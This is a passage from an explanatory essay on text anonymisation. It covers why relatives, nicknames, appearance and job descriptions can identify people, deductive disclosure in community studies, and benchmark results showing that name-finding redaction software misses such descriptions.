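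Readers who don't share the false belief may identify the wrong person. If a redacted file calls Jones "Smith's murderer", a reader who takes the words literally will look for the actual murderer instead of Jones. This error may protect the person described, but it can harm whoever the reader finds instead.

### Relatives and colleagues

"My father" is also a definite description, short for "the father of me". It links two people, so a reader who knows who is speaking can find the father, and a reader who recognises the father can work back to the speaker.

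A relation reveals more about a person when fewer people fit it. Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate their software with the sentence "Victoria Beckham is married to David Beckham", in which it masks both names. If it masked only hers, readers could still identify her from his, because he has one wife. If a text names a woman with three daughters, "her daughter" could be any of the three, and if it names a company with 200 employees, "one of its staff" could be any of the 200. A relation can also identify one person more precisely than the other. "A son of the harbour master" may fit four men, but "the father of" any one of them fits only the harbour master.

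Mentioning a relative can expose someone, even if the relative isn't named. Suppose a woman from the same region as the nurse with twins, which has 400,000 residents, says that her brother is one of the region's six judges. If each judge has two sisters living there, she is one of twelve people. The remark supplies $\log_2(400000/12)$, or about 15, of the 18.6 bits needed to single her out.

Pilán and colleagues asked their annotators to mask information about other people only if it gave a clue to the person they were protecting. In Shindler's case, the annotator masked his wife's Italian nationality, presumably because it hinted at the country he had moved to.

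That rule doesn't protect the relatives. If a reader recognises a patient whose notes mention that "his mother drank", the reader also learns something about the mother, who may never have been to the hospital. But a distant or common relation reveals almost nothing, because most people have a cousin who lives in another town.

### Appearance and habits

Appearance identifies people to those who have seen them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example from the philosophers Peter Ludlow and Stephen Neale, in which a teacher tells a class that she won't name names, then announces that a red-haired student in the front row cheated in the exam. On Russell's analysis of phrases with "a", her sentence means only that at least one such student cheated, but everyone in the room can see that only one student fits the description.

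A stranger who read the teacher's words a year later would need a class photograph to find the student. Habits can be just as hard for a stranger to trace. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a particular pronunciation error, which coworkers might recognise immediately but which no register records. Even people who know the group can hardly narrow the candidates from a common trait, such as brown hair, or from a habit nobody has witnessed, such as counting the stairs in an empty house.

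Outsiders can easily overlook traits that everyone in a place can see. The UK Data Service's *Disclosure Assessment* describes a survey of households in villages in northern Ghana. Each village had few respondents, so reviewers could tell from the numbers alone that village names were risky. They needed local knowledge to see that a household's fuel and wall material were risky too. A house with unusual walls is visible from the road, so anyone who has walked through the village may know whose it is.

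### Names, initials and usernames

Russell thought that ordinary names were disguised descriptions, with "Aristotle" standing for something like "the student of Plato who taught Alexander". Kripke argued that this can't be right, because Aristotle would still have been Aristotle if he had died at the age of two and never taught anyone. People can also refer to someone by name when their description of him is wrong. Many would say that Einstein invented the atom bomb, which he didn't, but they are still talking about Einstein.

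Kripke suggested that a name works through a chain of use. Someone names a baby or an adult, other people pick up the name, and each new speaker uses it for the same person. Some philosophers have tried to defend the older view by putting the chain inside the description, as in "the person this chain of uses leads back to". But such a description would not help a reader who has never come across the name.

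Nicknames fit Kripke's account well. Suppose the islanders call Ingrid Solheim "Lamps". A visitor can't work out who "Lamps" is from the word alone and has to ask someone who already uses it. The literal meaning can mislead, since people nickname very large men "Tiny". Epithets combine a name with a description. Americans call George Washington the father of his country, which praises what he did and serves as another name for him, but other countries use the same title for their own founders.

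There are $26^2 = 676$ possible pairs of initials, so in a region of 400,000 people, an average of about 590 share each pair. If all pairs were equally common, the chance that nobody else on a hospital ward with thirty staff shares a given nurse's initials would be $(1 - 1/676)^{29}$, or about 96%. Some pairs are more common than others, which lowers the figure, but "H.H." in an internal complaint will often identify one person.

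Usernames are at the other extreme, because most websites allow only one account to use each name. If someone has used the same username on several sites, a reader can search for it and may find a photograph or a surname on one of them. The accounts may belong to different people, though, since two strangers can choose the same name. A username used for only one post doesn't help readers identify its owner unless they can see the website's own records.

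### Whether a nickname is a direct identifier

Specialists usually treat nicknames as direct identifiers. In their guidelines, Pilán and colleagues list nicknames, aliases and usernames alongside passport numbers. A good argument for this is that, on the island, "Lamps" identifies Ingrid Solheim without any other clue, just as her legal name does. The usual objections, that two people can share a nickname and that a stranger would have to look up whom it refers to, also apply to legal names.

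On the other hand, a reader can look up a legal name in telephone directories, property registers and court records, hardly any of which list nicknames. To get from "Lamps" to a person, a reader needs background knowledge that only a few hundred people have, which makes the nickname look more like a quasi-identifier.

A world-famous nickname is the easiest case. "Posh Spice" identifies Victoria Beckham to hundreds of millions of people, and anyone else can look it up with a search engine. The nickname surely identifies her better than the surname on her birth certificate, and there is no sensible reason not to treat it as a direct identifier.

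Fans have given the nickname "The King" to a rock and roll singer, a golfer and a racing driver, among others. If four celebrities share it, it supplies about 31 of the 33 bits needed to single out one person in the world, and any mention of a guitar or a golf club would supply the rest. The nickname is therefore a quasi-identifier, though a very strong one. It may also refer to someone whose grandchildren call him the King, and then knowing which celebrities share the nickname doesn't help identify him.

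A program can apply this reasoning if the nicknames are on record. In *Bootstrapping Text Anonymization Models with Distant Supervision*, Papadopoulou, Lison and colleagues (2022) used Wikidata, the public database connected with Wikipedia, to build an index that links about 22 million terms, including names, nicknames, professions and birthplaces, to the people they belong to. Their program masks any term that fits fewer than five people, then checks pairs and larger combinations of the remaining terms. In one of their examples, only one person in the index fits both Lisbon and Freamunde, two Portuguese place names. The program handles nicknames without classifying them as direct or indirect identifiers, since it always masks a nickname that only one person has and masks one that twenty people share only when other details narrow the group.

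The village nickname "Lamps" isn't in Wikidata, so there is nothing to count. Papadopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that such gaps in the index cause problems. Both answers about the nickname's status are right for different readers, because it points islanders to one person but tells a reader in another country almost nothing.

A clerk usually can't control who will read a document, so it makes sense to treat an unfamiliar nickname as a direct identifier. Removing it seldom loses anything a researcher needs. The main exception is a text in which the nickname itself matters, such as a complaint about bullying at work. Wrongly keeping a nickname is more serious than removing one unnecessarily. If a clerk has instructions to remove only direct identifiers and files "Lamps" under quasi-identifiers, the nickname will stay in the letter and Ingrid Solheim's neighbours will still know who she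 is.

### Recognition behind pseudonyms

People who know one another's nicknames can often also tell who a pseudonym refers to. Social scientists have learnt this from interview studies and books about small communities, in which they routinely replace names with pseudonyms. They call it deductive disclosure when readers recognise someone from personal details they already know.

The best-known case began in January 1958, when the sociologists Arthur Vidich and Joseph Bensman published *Small Town in Mass Society*, a study of a town they called Springdale. *Academic Bureaucrats and Sensitive Townspeople*, written for Contingent Magazine by a historian who grew up in the town, recounts that Springdale was Candor, New York, and that within weeks a local newspaper complained that anyone who knew the town could readily identify the people in the book. The book described an "invisible government"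 of local men, and its characters included a minister and the school principal. The town had only one principal, so a false name could do little to hide that person's identity.

Urie Bronfenbrenner, who directed the Cornell University project that had collected the data, had asked Vidich to remove or revise several of these portraits. Vidich agreed, but the journal *Human Organization* compared the book with the list of objections and found that he hadn't made most of the changes. In his defence, Vidich argued that social science becomes dishonest if its writers adapt it to the reactions they expect. That is a reasonable answer to people who found the book unflattering, but a weaker one to people who had expected not to be recognisable. Still, he faced a real difficulty, because a study of who runs a small town is bound to describe a few people whose positions nobody else holds.

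The town responded in its Fourth of July parade. One float carried the members of the invisible government with bags over their heads and their fictitious names written on them. Another carried an effigy of "The Author" bending over a manure spreader. By then the pseudonyms had become nicknames, and in Candor "Sam Lee" identified a particular man as reliably as his real name did. The townspeople had almost certainly identified the right men, since several of those men discussed their portraits with a newspaper under their real names.

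According to the Online Ethics Center's *Author's Commentary on "Keeping Things Private"*, residents of the remote fishing community Carolyn Ellis studied in *Fisher Folk* (1986) also recognised themselves and their neighbours when they were given the book, and many were angry that she had published what they had told her. Recognising a neighbour is stronger evidence than recognising oneself, because it shows that someone else can identify the person described. People can nearly always recognise themselves because they remember what they said.

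Tolich (2004) named this danger in *Internal Confidentiality*. External confidentiality protects participants from readers who had no part in the research, while internal confidentiality protects them from one another. Internal confidentiality fails when insiders recognise what other insiders told the researcher in private. The Online Ethics Center counts William Whyte's *Street Corner Society* (1943) as another such failure, because the men in it knew one another intimately. Insiders may recognise a quarrel, a favourite joke or an opinion that someone has repeated for years, and an outside researcher can't always tell which details are distinctive.

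A single detail can identify someone in a small group. Relias Media's *Avoid 'deductive' disclosures by revamping informed consent* describes how Karen Kaiser interviewed women treated for breast cancer at a small centre. One, whom Kaiser calls Rachel, said she avoided the support group because she was a lesbian and felt she didn't fit in. The doctors knew her orientation, and she was possibly the centre's only openly lesbian patient. Kaiser had promised to present her findings to the staff, who could have learnt from Rachel's reasons, but she had also promised Rachel that nobody would be able to link her to the study. She found no way to keep both promises and left Rachel's account out.

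Kaiser later described the dilemma in a journal article, where she changed both Rachel's name and the centre's. To readers who don't know which centre it was, "a lesbian patient" could be any of thousands of women, but a nurse who had worked there might still recognise her.

Kaiser considers such cases rare, but she notes that no one has studied how often researchers remove valuable material to protect someone's identity. Some researchers withhold whole collections. *Counseling at all contacts for postpartum contraceptive use*, an interview study in a small part of Ethiopia, withholds its interviews because the researchers decided that no amount of de-identification could completely prevent local people from recognising the speakers. *Tracing anxious lives* (2026), which collected life stories in three central and eastern European countries, keeps its full interviews private for much the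 same reason. Both teams will consider requests from researchers who sign an agreement on how they will use the data.

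## Why name-finding software misses descriptions

A research team can read a few dozen interviews and decide which ones to withhold, but a hospital with a million letters needs software. Most redaction software relies on named-entity recognition (NER), but a neighbour can often recognise a patient without any names, places or dates. Here is another invented letter about Ingrid Solheim, the lighthouse keeper:

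> Ingrid Solheim came to the clinic in Skarvik on 3 March with burns from the ferry fire. Everyone calls her Lamps because she keeps the lighthouse. Solheim's brother, the harbour master, drove her home.

### From a letter to a redacted letter

The software first splits the letter into tokens, which are words, punctuation marks and pieces of rare words. It then gives each token a label for the type of expression it belongs to and its position in that expression. A typical system might label some of the tokens like this:

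| Token | Type | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Ingrid | person | beginning |
| Sol | person | inside |
| heim | person | end |
| Skarvik | place | single token |
| 3 | date | beginning |
| March | date | end |
| ferry | none | |
| fire | none | |
| Lamps | none | |
| lighthouse | none | |

The software's model learns these labels from texts that people have marked, and it uses the words on both sides of each token as context. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes spaCy, a widely used open-source program, as working this way. Presidio, Microsoft's open-source redaction tool, uses spaCy to find names by default and adds fixed patterns for items with a regular form, such as phone numbers.

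Next, the software joins the labelled tokens into expressions. If it took the most probable label for each token separately, it might produce a name with a beginning and no end. OpenAI's small redaction model avoids this by scoring whole sequences of labels, as *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) explains. For each token, the model estimates the probability of 33 labels: four positions for each of eight types of expression, plus one label for everything else. It then picks the best-scoring sequence for the whole text, excluding impossible sequences. Users can adjust the scoring to mask more or less text.

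Finally, the software replaces each expression with a placeholder. Bold type marks the clues that survive:

> PERSON_1 came to the clinic in PLACE_1 on DATE_1 with **burns from the ferry fire**. Everyone calls **her Lamps** because she **keeps the lighthouse**. PERSON_1's **brother, the harbour master**, drove her home.

Apart from the nickname, the software has found everything it was built to find, but anyone on the island can still identify the patient.

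### No category for the expression

The lighthouse, the harbour master and the fire stay in the text because they are not named entities. Papadopoulou and colleagues point out that the same is true of many occupations, educational backgrounds, physical features and causes of death. In the sentence "Percy Parke Lewis (1885-1962) was an American architect", the standard NER model they tested missed "architect".

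Privacy Filter's eight types are personal names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and passwords or other secrets. None of them covers a job, a family tie or an event. This is partly deliberate, since de Bourcy and colleagues trained the model to focus on personal identifiers and often leave the surrounding context alone.

Developers can add categories, but descriptions are harder to recognise than names. Kleinberg and colleagues' open-source tool, Textwash, has one category for occupations and another for "other identifying attributes". They calculated an F1 score for each category, which combines precision (the share of tokens the tool put in the category that belonged there) and recall (the share of tokens belonging in the category that the tool put there). The score was 95% for dates and 92% for surnames, but 69% for other identifying attributes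 and only 52% for occupations.

Kleinberg and colleagues note that Textwash may remove a word even if it puts the word in the wrong category. Their figures imply that it left only about 5% of sensitive tokens in place. But just 307 of the roughly 31,000 sensitive tokens in the test were occupations, so Textwash could have left many of those in place with almost no effect on the overall percentage.

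Papadopoulou and colleagues tried to fill the gap with word lists. They collected the values of 240 of the properties that Wikidata records about people, such as hairstyle, position held and manner of death. They used the lists and a standard NER model to label 5,000 documents automatically, then trained a new model on those documents, and the new model found the word "architect".

On Wikipedia biographies, the new model's F1 score was 67% for demographic attributes, which include jobs, and 56% for miscellaneous details. On judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, these scores fell to 16% and 6%, while those for people and dates rose slightly, to 96% and 95%. Some errors were harmless confusions between categories, such as when an annotator labelled "life imprisonment" a quantity and the model labelled it miscellaneous. Ignoring categories, the model found 93% of the words in the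 judgments that annotators had marked as personal information. But most of those words were in names, dates and organisations, so the model could reach 93% and still miss many descriptions.

The miscellaneous category is hard to cover with a list because it has no clear limits. Papadopoulou and colleagues found that it contained events, quotations, illnesses, works of art, criminal offences, laws, and leftovers such as "basketball skills". A list might well include "lighthouse keeper", but it is less likely to include "keeps the lighthouse", and it won't include a local ferry fire unless someone has recorded it.

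### Nicknames that look like ordinary words

Most NER systems have a category for "Lamps", since a nickname is a kind of name, but the word is hard to recognize as one because it looks like a plural noun. The capital letter and the words "everyone calls her" help. In a test by de Bourcy and colleagues, Privacy Filter found 88% of names that stood alone and 99% of names introduced by a phrase just before them. The software might therefore catch "Lamps" in this letter but miss it in a later one that begins "Lamps was out again last night".

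Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, tested names that are easy to mistake for something else. They collected about 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from a place, an organisation, a syndrome, a mineral or a bacterium. For example, the surname Adomite resembles the mineral adamite. They put the names into short passages where either meaning would fit, such as one about finding "traces of" Adomite at a work site.

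Flair, an NER program, found 96.5% of common American first names but only 83% of the ambiguous names and 41% of those that resembled minerals. OpenAI's GPT-5, a much larger general-purpose model from 2025, did worse, finding 72% of the ambiguous names and 12% of the mineral-like ones. Volunteers recognised about two thirds of a sample of ambiguous names, although Pham and colleagues had filled that sample with names that language models often got wrong. The passages were meant to be confusing, so software should miss fewer names in ordinary documents.

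Pham and colleagues also ran a smaller test closer to the problem of nicknames. They gave three language models more than 4,000 Reddit usernames that look like hyphenated phrases, such as "day-of-the-dog". The best of the three, GPT-5-mini, found 37% of them, compared with 87% of the usernames of very active accounts. Gemini 2.5 Flash found 20% and 82%, respectively. Newer models have generally done better on the ambiguous names and may have improved on usernames too. But a village nickname is probably harder to find than a username, because it has no hyphens to make it stand out.

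The 2025 paper *Unmasking the Reality of PII Masking Models* (PII means personally identifiable information) lists other sources of confusion, including abbreviations, names shared by people and places, and people introduced in one section of a document and mentioned again in another.

### One missed mention

Software has to remove every mention of a name to hide it. *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) includes a conversation in which someone introduces himself as John Barker and a chatbot repeats the name. GLiNER, a program that finds the types of expression its user specifies, removed the name from the introduction but not from the chatbot's reply.

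Ordinary recall would count that as one success and one failure. Pilán and colleagues therefore proposed entity-level recall, which counts a person, place or other entity as hidden only if the software masks all its mentions:

$$\text{entity-level recall} = \frac{\text{entities with every mention masked}}{\text{entities that needed masking}}$$

A name that occurs four times counts as a failure if the software masks only three of the mentions. If software had a 95% chance of catching each mention, and its errors were independent, it would have an 81% chance of completely hiding a name that occurs four times and only a 36% chance for one that occurs twenty times. In practice the errors are probably not independent, because software that recognises a name once tends to recognise it again.

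Annotators often disagree about what needs masking, so entity-level recall counts each annotator's decisions separately. In an example from Pilán and colleagues, a British researcher has brought a case against Sweden. One annotator masks "British" and the date as quasi-identifiers, while the other masks the date, "researcher" and "Kingdom of Sweden". Software that masks only the date matches one decision by each annotator, or two of the five, so its recall is 40%.

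Nicknames can also be hard to detect because the software may need to connect them with an explanation several pages earlier. De Bourcy and colleagues tested a similar case, in which a user says that "marigold" will stand for an electricity account number and gives the number much later, next to the code word. Privacy Filter missed more of these numbers as the distance from the explanation grew. A likely reason, they write, is that its training texts contained few such cases. The model's design probably contributes too, because in each of its eight layers a token can draw on only the 128 tokens to either side.

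### Details that identify someone only in combination

Standard NER software doesn't check how many people fit a combination of expressions. In the statement by the nurse with twins who took part in a charity swim, it would treat "nurse" the same way whether or not the text also mentioned the twins and the swim. Adding a category for occupations wouldn't solve this, because the software would either mask every mention of "nurse", even in texts that fit thousands of people, or leave them all in.

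Papadopoulou and colleagues tested a method that does account for how details relate to one another. It hides one expression and measures how much harder another becomes for a language model to predict. In a biography of Michael Linder, an American television producer, hiding "television producer" lowered the predicted probability of "American" from about 99% to 13%, assuming the published figures are natural logarithms. The method would mask "television producer" if the drop were large enough. However, it measures how well one phrase predicts another, not how many people fit both. "Twins" barely helps a language model predict "charity swim", but together they narrow the candidates far more than either does alone.

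### Removing too much

Software that searches for types of expression has no information about whose identity the document should protect. If the doctor had added that the clinic follows the Ministry of Health's guidelines of 12 May 2021, the software would probably have masked the ministry and the date, although neither would help identify the patient.

De Bourcy and colleagues saw this effect when they tested Privacy Filter on SPY, a collection of artificial legal and medical questions in which only information about the person asking counts as personal. The filter's precision was 41%, partly because it also masked details of other people. After further training on a tenth of the collection's training texts, its precision rose to 96%. A model can therefore learn whom to protect if the documents follow a consistent pattern, but the user needs labelled examples of that pattern.

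Some over-masking is clumsy. Krčo and colleagues reproduce a transcript redacted with Microsoft's Azure language service, in which "know" became "k\*\*\*" and "honestly" became "h\*\*\*stly". Presumably the service had marked "now" as a time and "one" as a number, and the redaction then removed those letters wherever they occurred. The transcript also lost the words "friends" and "people", but kept "STEM", the subject of the youth programme it discussed.

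### What placeholders reveal

Even a correct placeholder gives the reader information. PLACE_1 shows that the writer named a place, and if PLACE_2 never appears, the writer named only one. The numbers also show which removed expressions are the same. Kleinberg and colleagues print a description of the singer Sam Smith in which Textwash gave two famous third cousins, a singer and an actor, the same surname label. A reader can therefore look for a singer and an actor who share a surname, a clue that a plain black bar would have hidden. Nobody who tried to identify Smith from that description succeeded, so the clue was not enough on its own.

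### Scores on court judgments

In 2022, Pilán and colleagues tested three kinds of software on their benchmark of court judgments, in which law students had marked what needed masking. The results are now mainly of historical interest, but they show that software can score well and still miss descriptions. The first two columns give entity-level recall, and the last gives the share of masked words that annotators thought needed masking.

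| Software | Direct identifiers masked | Quasi-identifiers masked | Masked words that needed masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| General NER model | 94% | 87% | 44% |
| Presidio, default settings | 46% | 76% | 76% |
| Presidio, also masking organisations | 46% | 80% | 54% |
| Longformer, trained on the benchmark | 100% | 92% | 84% |

The general model masked 18 types of expression, including laws, languages and sums of money. It hid 87% of the quasi-identifiers, but more than half of the words it masked did not need masking. Presidio masked fewer types and was more precise. It scored low on direct identifiers because it missed every court case number, a type it was not built to find. The general model caught these numbers only because they happened to fit its category for numerals.

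Pilán and colleagues trained Longformer, a language model designed for long documents, directly on the students' decisions to mask or keep each expression, without first assigning it a type. They penalized missing an expression ten times as heavily as masking one unnecessarily. In a preliminary test, this raised the share of quasi-identifiers masked from 85% with equal penalties to 94%, but lowered precision from 93% to 80%.

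Even this model had particular trouble with demographic attributes and miscellaneous details, which usually aren't named entities, and with organisations, where the hard part is deciding which to mask.

Demographic and miscellaneous expressions make up only about 8% of the mentions that annotators marked as quasi-identifiers across the whole benchmark. A program could miss all of them, including every job title, and still mask the other 92% or so. That figure isn't directly comparable with those in the table, because entity-level recall is calculated differently. NER is good at finding dates and places, which make up most of the marked mentions, but poor at finding descriptive phrases.

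The trained model also did well on Wikipedia biographies, which it had not been trained on. It masked 92% of the quasi-identifiers, compared with 80% for the general model, but its precision fell to 71%.

### Measuring risk instead of recall

Recall gives every detail the same weight. Suppose a letter about a patient contains ten identifying clues. A program that masks nine of them but leaves "keeps the lighthouse" has 90% recall, yet the patient is as easy to find as before. Another program might mask only five, including the lighthouse clue, and leave the patient's sex, nationality, marital status, schooling and county. Its recall is 50%, but thousands of people may fit what remains.

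Krčo and colleagues designed RAT-Bench to measure the risk of re-identification directly. They took records from a US census survey and used up to nine details from each: state, sex, date of birth, race, marital status, education, employment status, occupation and citizenship. Because the survey shows how these details occur together, they could estimate how many Americans share any combination. They selected 100 people who could each be identified from five of the details with at least 90% probability, so the benchmark represents people who are unusually easy to identify.

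For each person, the researchers invented a direct identifier, such as a name or phone number. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, then wrote a medical consultation, a chatbot conversation or a meeting that included the details. It wrote three versions:

- In the plain version, a speaker might say "I am divorced."
- In the version with non-standard wording, the same person might say "I'm not married any more."
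- In the implied version, the speaker might mention only that things changed after a separation. This version left out the direct identifier, since nobody can hint at a phone number.

Krčo and colleagues ran 12 anonymisation tools on the texts and had GPT-4.1 guess the details from what was left. They counted a person as re-identified if GPT-4.1 recovered the direct identifier, or if fewer than five people in the United States were likely to share the details it guessed correctly. The table gives the proportion of people re-identified from the output of each of the six NER-based tools and of the most effective of the five combinations of a language model and a set of redaction instructions.

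| Tool | Plainly stated | Non-standard wording | Implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| No anonymisation | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Azure | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| Presidio | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| Scrubadub | 37% | 89% | 29% |
| GLiNER | 67% | 71% | 28% |
| UniNER | 41% | 81% | 37% |
| Textwash | 39% | 55% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 with Anthropic's instructions | 26% | 58% | 19% |
| Average of all 12 tools | 44% | 69% | 28% |

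When details were stated plainly, most tools removed the direct identifiers, and the remaining risk came mainly from combinations of other details. NER-based tools also missed direct identifiers in non-standard wording, such as phone numbers written in words and a name spelled out letter by letter. Language models handled these better, but GPT-4.1's overall rate still rose from 26% to 58%.

The tools did little to prevent identification from implied details. GPT-4.1 could identify only 32% of the people from the original texts, and anonymisation lowered this to 28% on average. A better guesser might identify more. With only 100 people, differences of a few percentage points between individual tools could be due to chance, which probably explains why UniNER seems to have made people easier to identify.

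Except for dates of birth, states and races, the tools seldom hid a given type of detail from GPT-4.1 in more than 20% of the texts where the model could otherwise have found it. Occupations were among the details that survived. In one transcript, a person says they work "specifically as a gaming services worker". Azure removed "work" and "worker" but left "gaming services".

Azure had the lowest average risk for explicitly stated details, but it achieved this by removing a lot of harmless text. GPT-4.1 kept more of the original wording. For 50 plainly worded texts, the re-identification rate after using Presidio rose from 48% in English to 88% in Spanish and 86% in Chinese, while Azure's rate hardly changed.

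Krčo and colleagues also tested a method in which one language model repeatedly rewrites a text while another tries to guess the personal details. With a full list of the details to hide, the method reduced the rate for plainly worded texts to 2%. The rate was 44% with five details chosen at random from the list and 56% with Presidio's list of types. Even a powerful model therefore protects much less well if its instructions leave out the details that matter.

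RAT-Bench has no nicknames, and its occupations are census categories such as "mechanical engineers" rather than unique positions such as harbour master. Its estimates also assume that someone could look up everyone in the country by these nine details. It is therefore a good test of whether software removes combinations of common facts, but it can't measure how often software leaves in a village nickname or a mention of a local fire.

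### Detectors that use relations

Several new detectors of personal information appeared in 2026. *GLiNER2-PII* (2026) introduced a multilingual one, and NVIDIA and OpenAI released theirs in March and April. In October, *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) presented a compact model that covers 12 types of structured identifier and outperforms larger models at much lower cost. These models make it cheaper to find names and numbers, but they don't solve the problem of descriptions that reveal who someone is.

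*ReCoPII* (Lee, 2026) tackles over-masking by looking at relations between the people, organisations and other items in a document. In one example, a financial document contains two bank accounts linked to the same company, one into which it pays an employee's salary and one into which it receives customers' payments. An ordinary detector would mask both account numbers, but Lee's labels protect the employee's and leave the company's readable.

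To produce these labels, a language model classifies each relation in a document as personal if it gives information about a particular person or helps to identify one. An item is masked if any of its relations is personal or if it has no relations. Lee used this rule to build a collection of 1,857 artificial Korean documents and trained models on it.

People who checked a sample agreed with 88% of the labels that allowed an item to stay, but with just 26% when Lee used a simpler rule that protected only the document's author. On items that people had checked, detectors that masked everything they found removed about 99% of the mentions that could have stayed. The four models that met Lee's limit on missed information removed only 2.5% to 5% of those mentions, and left 1% to 4% of the mentions that needed masking at least partly readable.

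The results were weaker on documents that a separate program had written from scratch. There, the models removed 11% to 34% of the mentions that could have stayed, although ordinary detectors removed at least 88%. In Lee's main collection, nearly all of these mentions were in sentences added later, so the models may partly have learned to recognise those sentences. Nobody has shown that the method works on real documents or in other languages.

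A version that decided directly whether to mask each item was slightly more accurate than one that predicted the relations first, so the models don't need to predict relations when they process a new document. The relations were useful mainly for producing the training labels, though they also let a user trace why a model masked something.

Lee's categories are broader than Privacy Filter's because they include job positions, departments and workplaces. They could cover "harbour master", but not the ferry fire. The method also assesses each item by its own relations and doesn't count how many people match a combination of harmless-looking items.

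### What NER does well

The case for NER is strongest for direct identifiers. De Bourcy and colleagues report that Privacy Filter found 98% of the relevant tokens in a large multilingual collection of artificial texts, with a precision of 94%. They left out types of information that the filter has no category for, so the result applies to names, addresses, numbers and similar items. Finding these is still worthwhile, since a reader who has the patient's name doesn't need indirect clues to identify them.

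NER also needs little computing power. Privacy Filter labels a text in a single pass instead of generating a new version word by word, and it is small enough to run on a laptop or in a web browser. A hospital can therefore process its letters without sending them to another company. Kleinberg and colleagues required Textwash to work offline for this reason. An outside service might redact a letter better, but the hospital would first have to give it the unredacted text.

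A larger model isn't always more reliable, either. In the test of ambiguous names, Flair found more of them than GPT-5 did and never labelled anything else as a person. NER makes sense as a first step for a hospital with too many letters to redact by hand, provided someone then checks the remaining text for descriptions. In Ingrid Solheim's letter, the checker would need to deal with the nickname, the fire, the lighthouse and the harbour master.

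## How world knowledge turns a description into a name

Once the software has removed Ingrid Solheim's name from her letter, the text no longer includes the lighthouse keeper's name. To identify her, readers must already know who keeps the lighthouse or look it up.

### From clue to name

To get from a description to a name, a reader usually notices a clue, thinks of or looks up people it could fit, discards those who don't match the rest of the text, and then checks the best remaining candidate.

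In an example from Kleinberg and colleagues, their tool Textwash edited a text about the actor Daniel Craig, removing the character he was known for, the film title, his date of birth and the places where he had lived. The text still mentioned that he had confirmed one film would be his last in a series, and a reader who correctly named him gave this as the clue. The reader didn't explain further, but could have started with actors who had left a long film series, ruled out those who never announced it, and checked that Craig's parents had divorced when he was young, which the text also mentioned.

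The process can fail at any step. Many readers who couldn't identify the singer Ed Sheeran had noticed the ginger hair and the pop music. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that these clues together could have identified him, so these readers probably failed at the second step.

Readers can get the facts they need from memory or from documents, then use inference to connect them with the text. If a description lists "Money on My Mind" among a singer's hits, a reader who remembers that Sam Smith sang it can infer the name in one short step. A reader who doesn't remember can search for the title, which is retrieval. Software can do this too, and *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) tests language models that search the web on their own.

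The source of the facts affects who is at risk. A reader who relies on memory mostly threatens people whom many others have written or talked about, but retrieval can expose anyone with a matching document that the reader can access.

### How often people recognised the descriptions

Kleinberg and colleagues evaluated Textwash with a motivated intruder test, in which people or models try to identify the person behind an anonymised text. First, 401 volunteers wrote 1,202 short descriptions of ten people who are very famous in Britain, ten who have a Wikipedia page but are little known, and ten invented people. After Textwash anonymised the descriptions, another 366 people read ten each, tried to name the person described, and reported which part of the text had revealed who it was.

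The readers identified 18% of the descriptions of famous people, 2% of those of little-known people and 1% of those of invented people. Nobody can know or look up an invented person, so readers could name one only if Textwash had missed the name. The difference between the 2% and the 1% could be due to chance. However, the readers earned £1.50 for ten texts and had little reason to search for long, whereas a journalist or a suspicious employer might try much harder.

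The scoring also makes the figures look lower. Kleinberg and colleagues scored each answer by how closely its letters matched the true name, and counted a person as identified if the average score across everyone who read the text was high enough. About three people read each text, so one correct answer usually wouldn't have been enough, although in practice one reader who recognises the person can tell everyone else.

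For a second study, 200 volunteers wrote 1,080 new descriptions of 20 famous people, including the original ten. The 222 readers identified the person in 26% of the texts. The table shows the results for the ten people who appeared in both studies, with clues that successful readers reported in the first study.

| Person | First study | Second study | Clues reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Smith | 33% | 16% | song titles |
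| Daniel Radcliffe | 30% | 10% | Harry Potter |
| Ed Sheeran | 29% | 45% | ginger hair, songs |
| Elton John | 25% | 39% | glasses, songs |
| Adele | 18% | 39% | weight loss, song titles |
| Emma Watson | 17% | 24% | Harry Potter, feminism |
| Hugh Grant | 11% | 23% | Bridget Jones |
| Christian Bale | 8% | 10% | Batman |
| Mick Jagger | 7% | 9% | the Rolling Stones |
| Benedict Cumberbatch | 5% | 7% | Doctor Strange, Sherlock |

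The ten are all very famous, so fame alone can't explain why their rates differ, or why the rate for Radcliffe fell by two thirds between the studies while the rate for Adele doubled. Each figure is based on only about 40 to 60 texts, so some of the change is chance. The rest probably depends on which details the volunteers mentioned and which of those details Textwash missed.

Among the ten new people, readers identified the footballer David Beckham from 55% of the descriptions of him, but the actress Judi Dench from only 5% of hers. Beckham was easy to identify partly because some texts mentioned that he had married Posh Spice.

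Some of the clues in the table, such as "Batman", are names that Textwash should have removed. Readers also reported names they had worked out for themselves. One reader who identified the racing driver Lewis Hamilton wrote that Hamilton had criticised people for their silence on the murder of George Floyd. Textwash had removed Floyd's name, so the reader must have filled it in. The list of clues therefore mixes what readers saw with what they inferred, and it does not show that they succeeded mainly because Textwash missed names.

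Kleinberg and colleagues also compared the texts in which readers identified the person with those in which they didn't. Textwash had removed slightly less from the first group, an average of 21.5% of the words compared with 22.9%. The texts in that group did not contain rarer words, and their wording was no harder for a language model to predict. "Ginger", "hair" and "last film" are ordinary words. They identify someone because of what people know about that person, so software can't find them by looking for unusual language.

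### Two descriptions of Ed Sheeran

Every reader of one description of Ed Sheeran identified him, but no reader of another description did. Each description had about three readers, so the contrast is only an illustration.

The description that nobody recognised contains more biographical facts. It says he was born in Halifax, which Textwash had failed to remove, and describes him as a singer, songwriter and record producer who once appeared in a soap opera while visiting the country for a performance. It also mentions his wealth and international fame.

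The description that everyone recognised is chatty and vague. Its writer mentions ginger hair, glasses and a new baby, and admits to not knowing what else to write. But Textwash had failed to remove "shape of you", the title of one of the singer's best-known songs. Readers recognised him even though the writer wrongly calls the song an album.

Millions of people know what Sheeran looks like, but few know where he was born. A widely known detail is therefore a better clue than a precise one for a reader who relies on memory. A reader with a search engine might identify him just as easily from his birthplace in Halifax and his part in a soap opera, because both are simple to look up.

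### GPT-3.5 as the intruder

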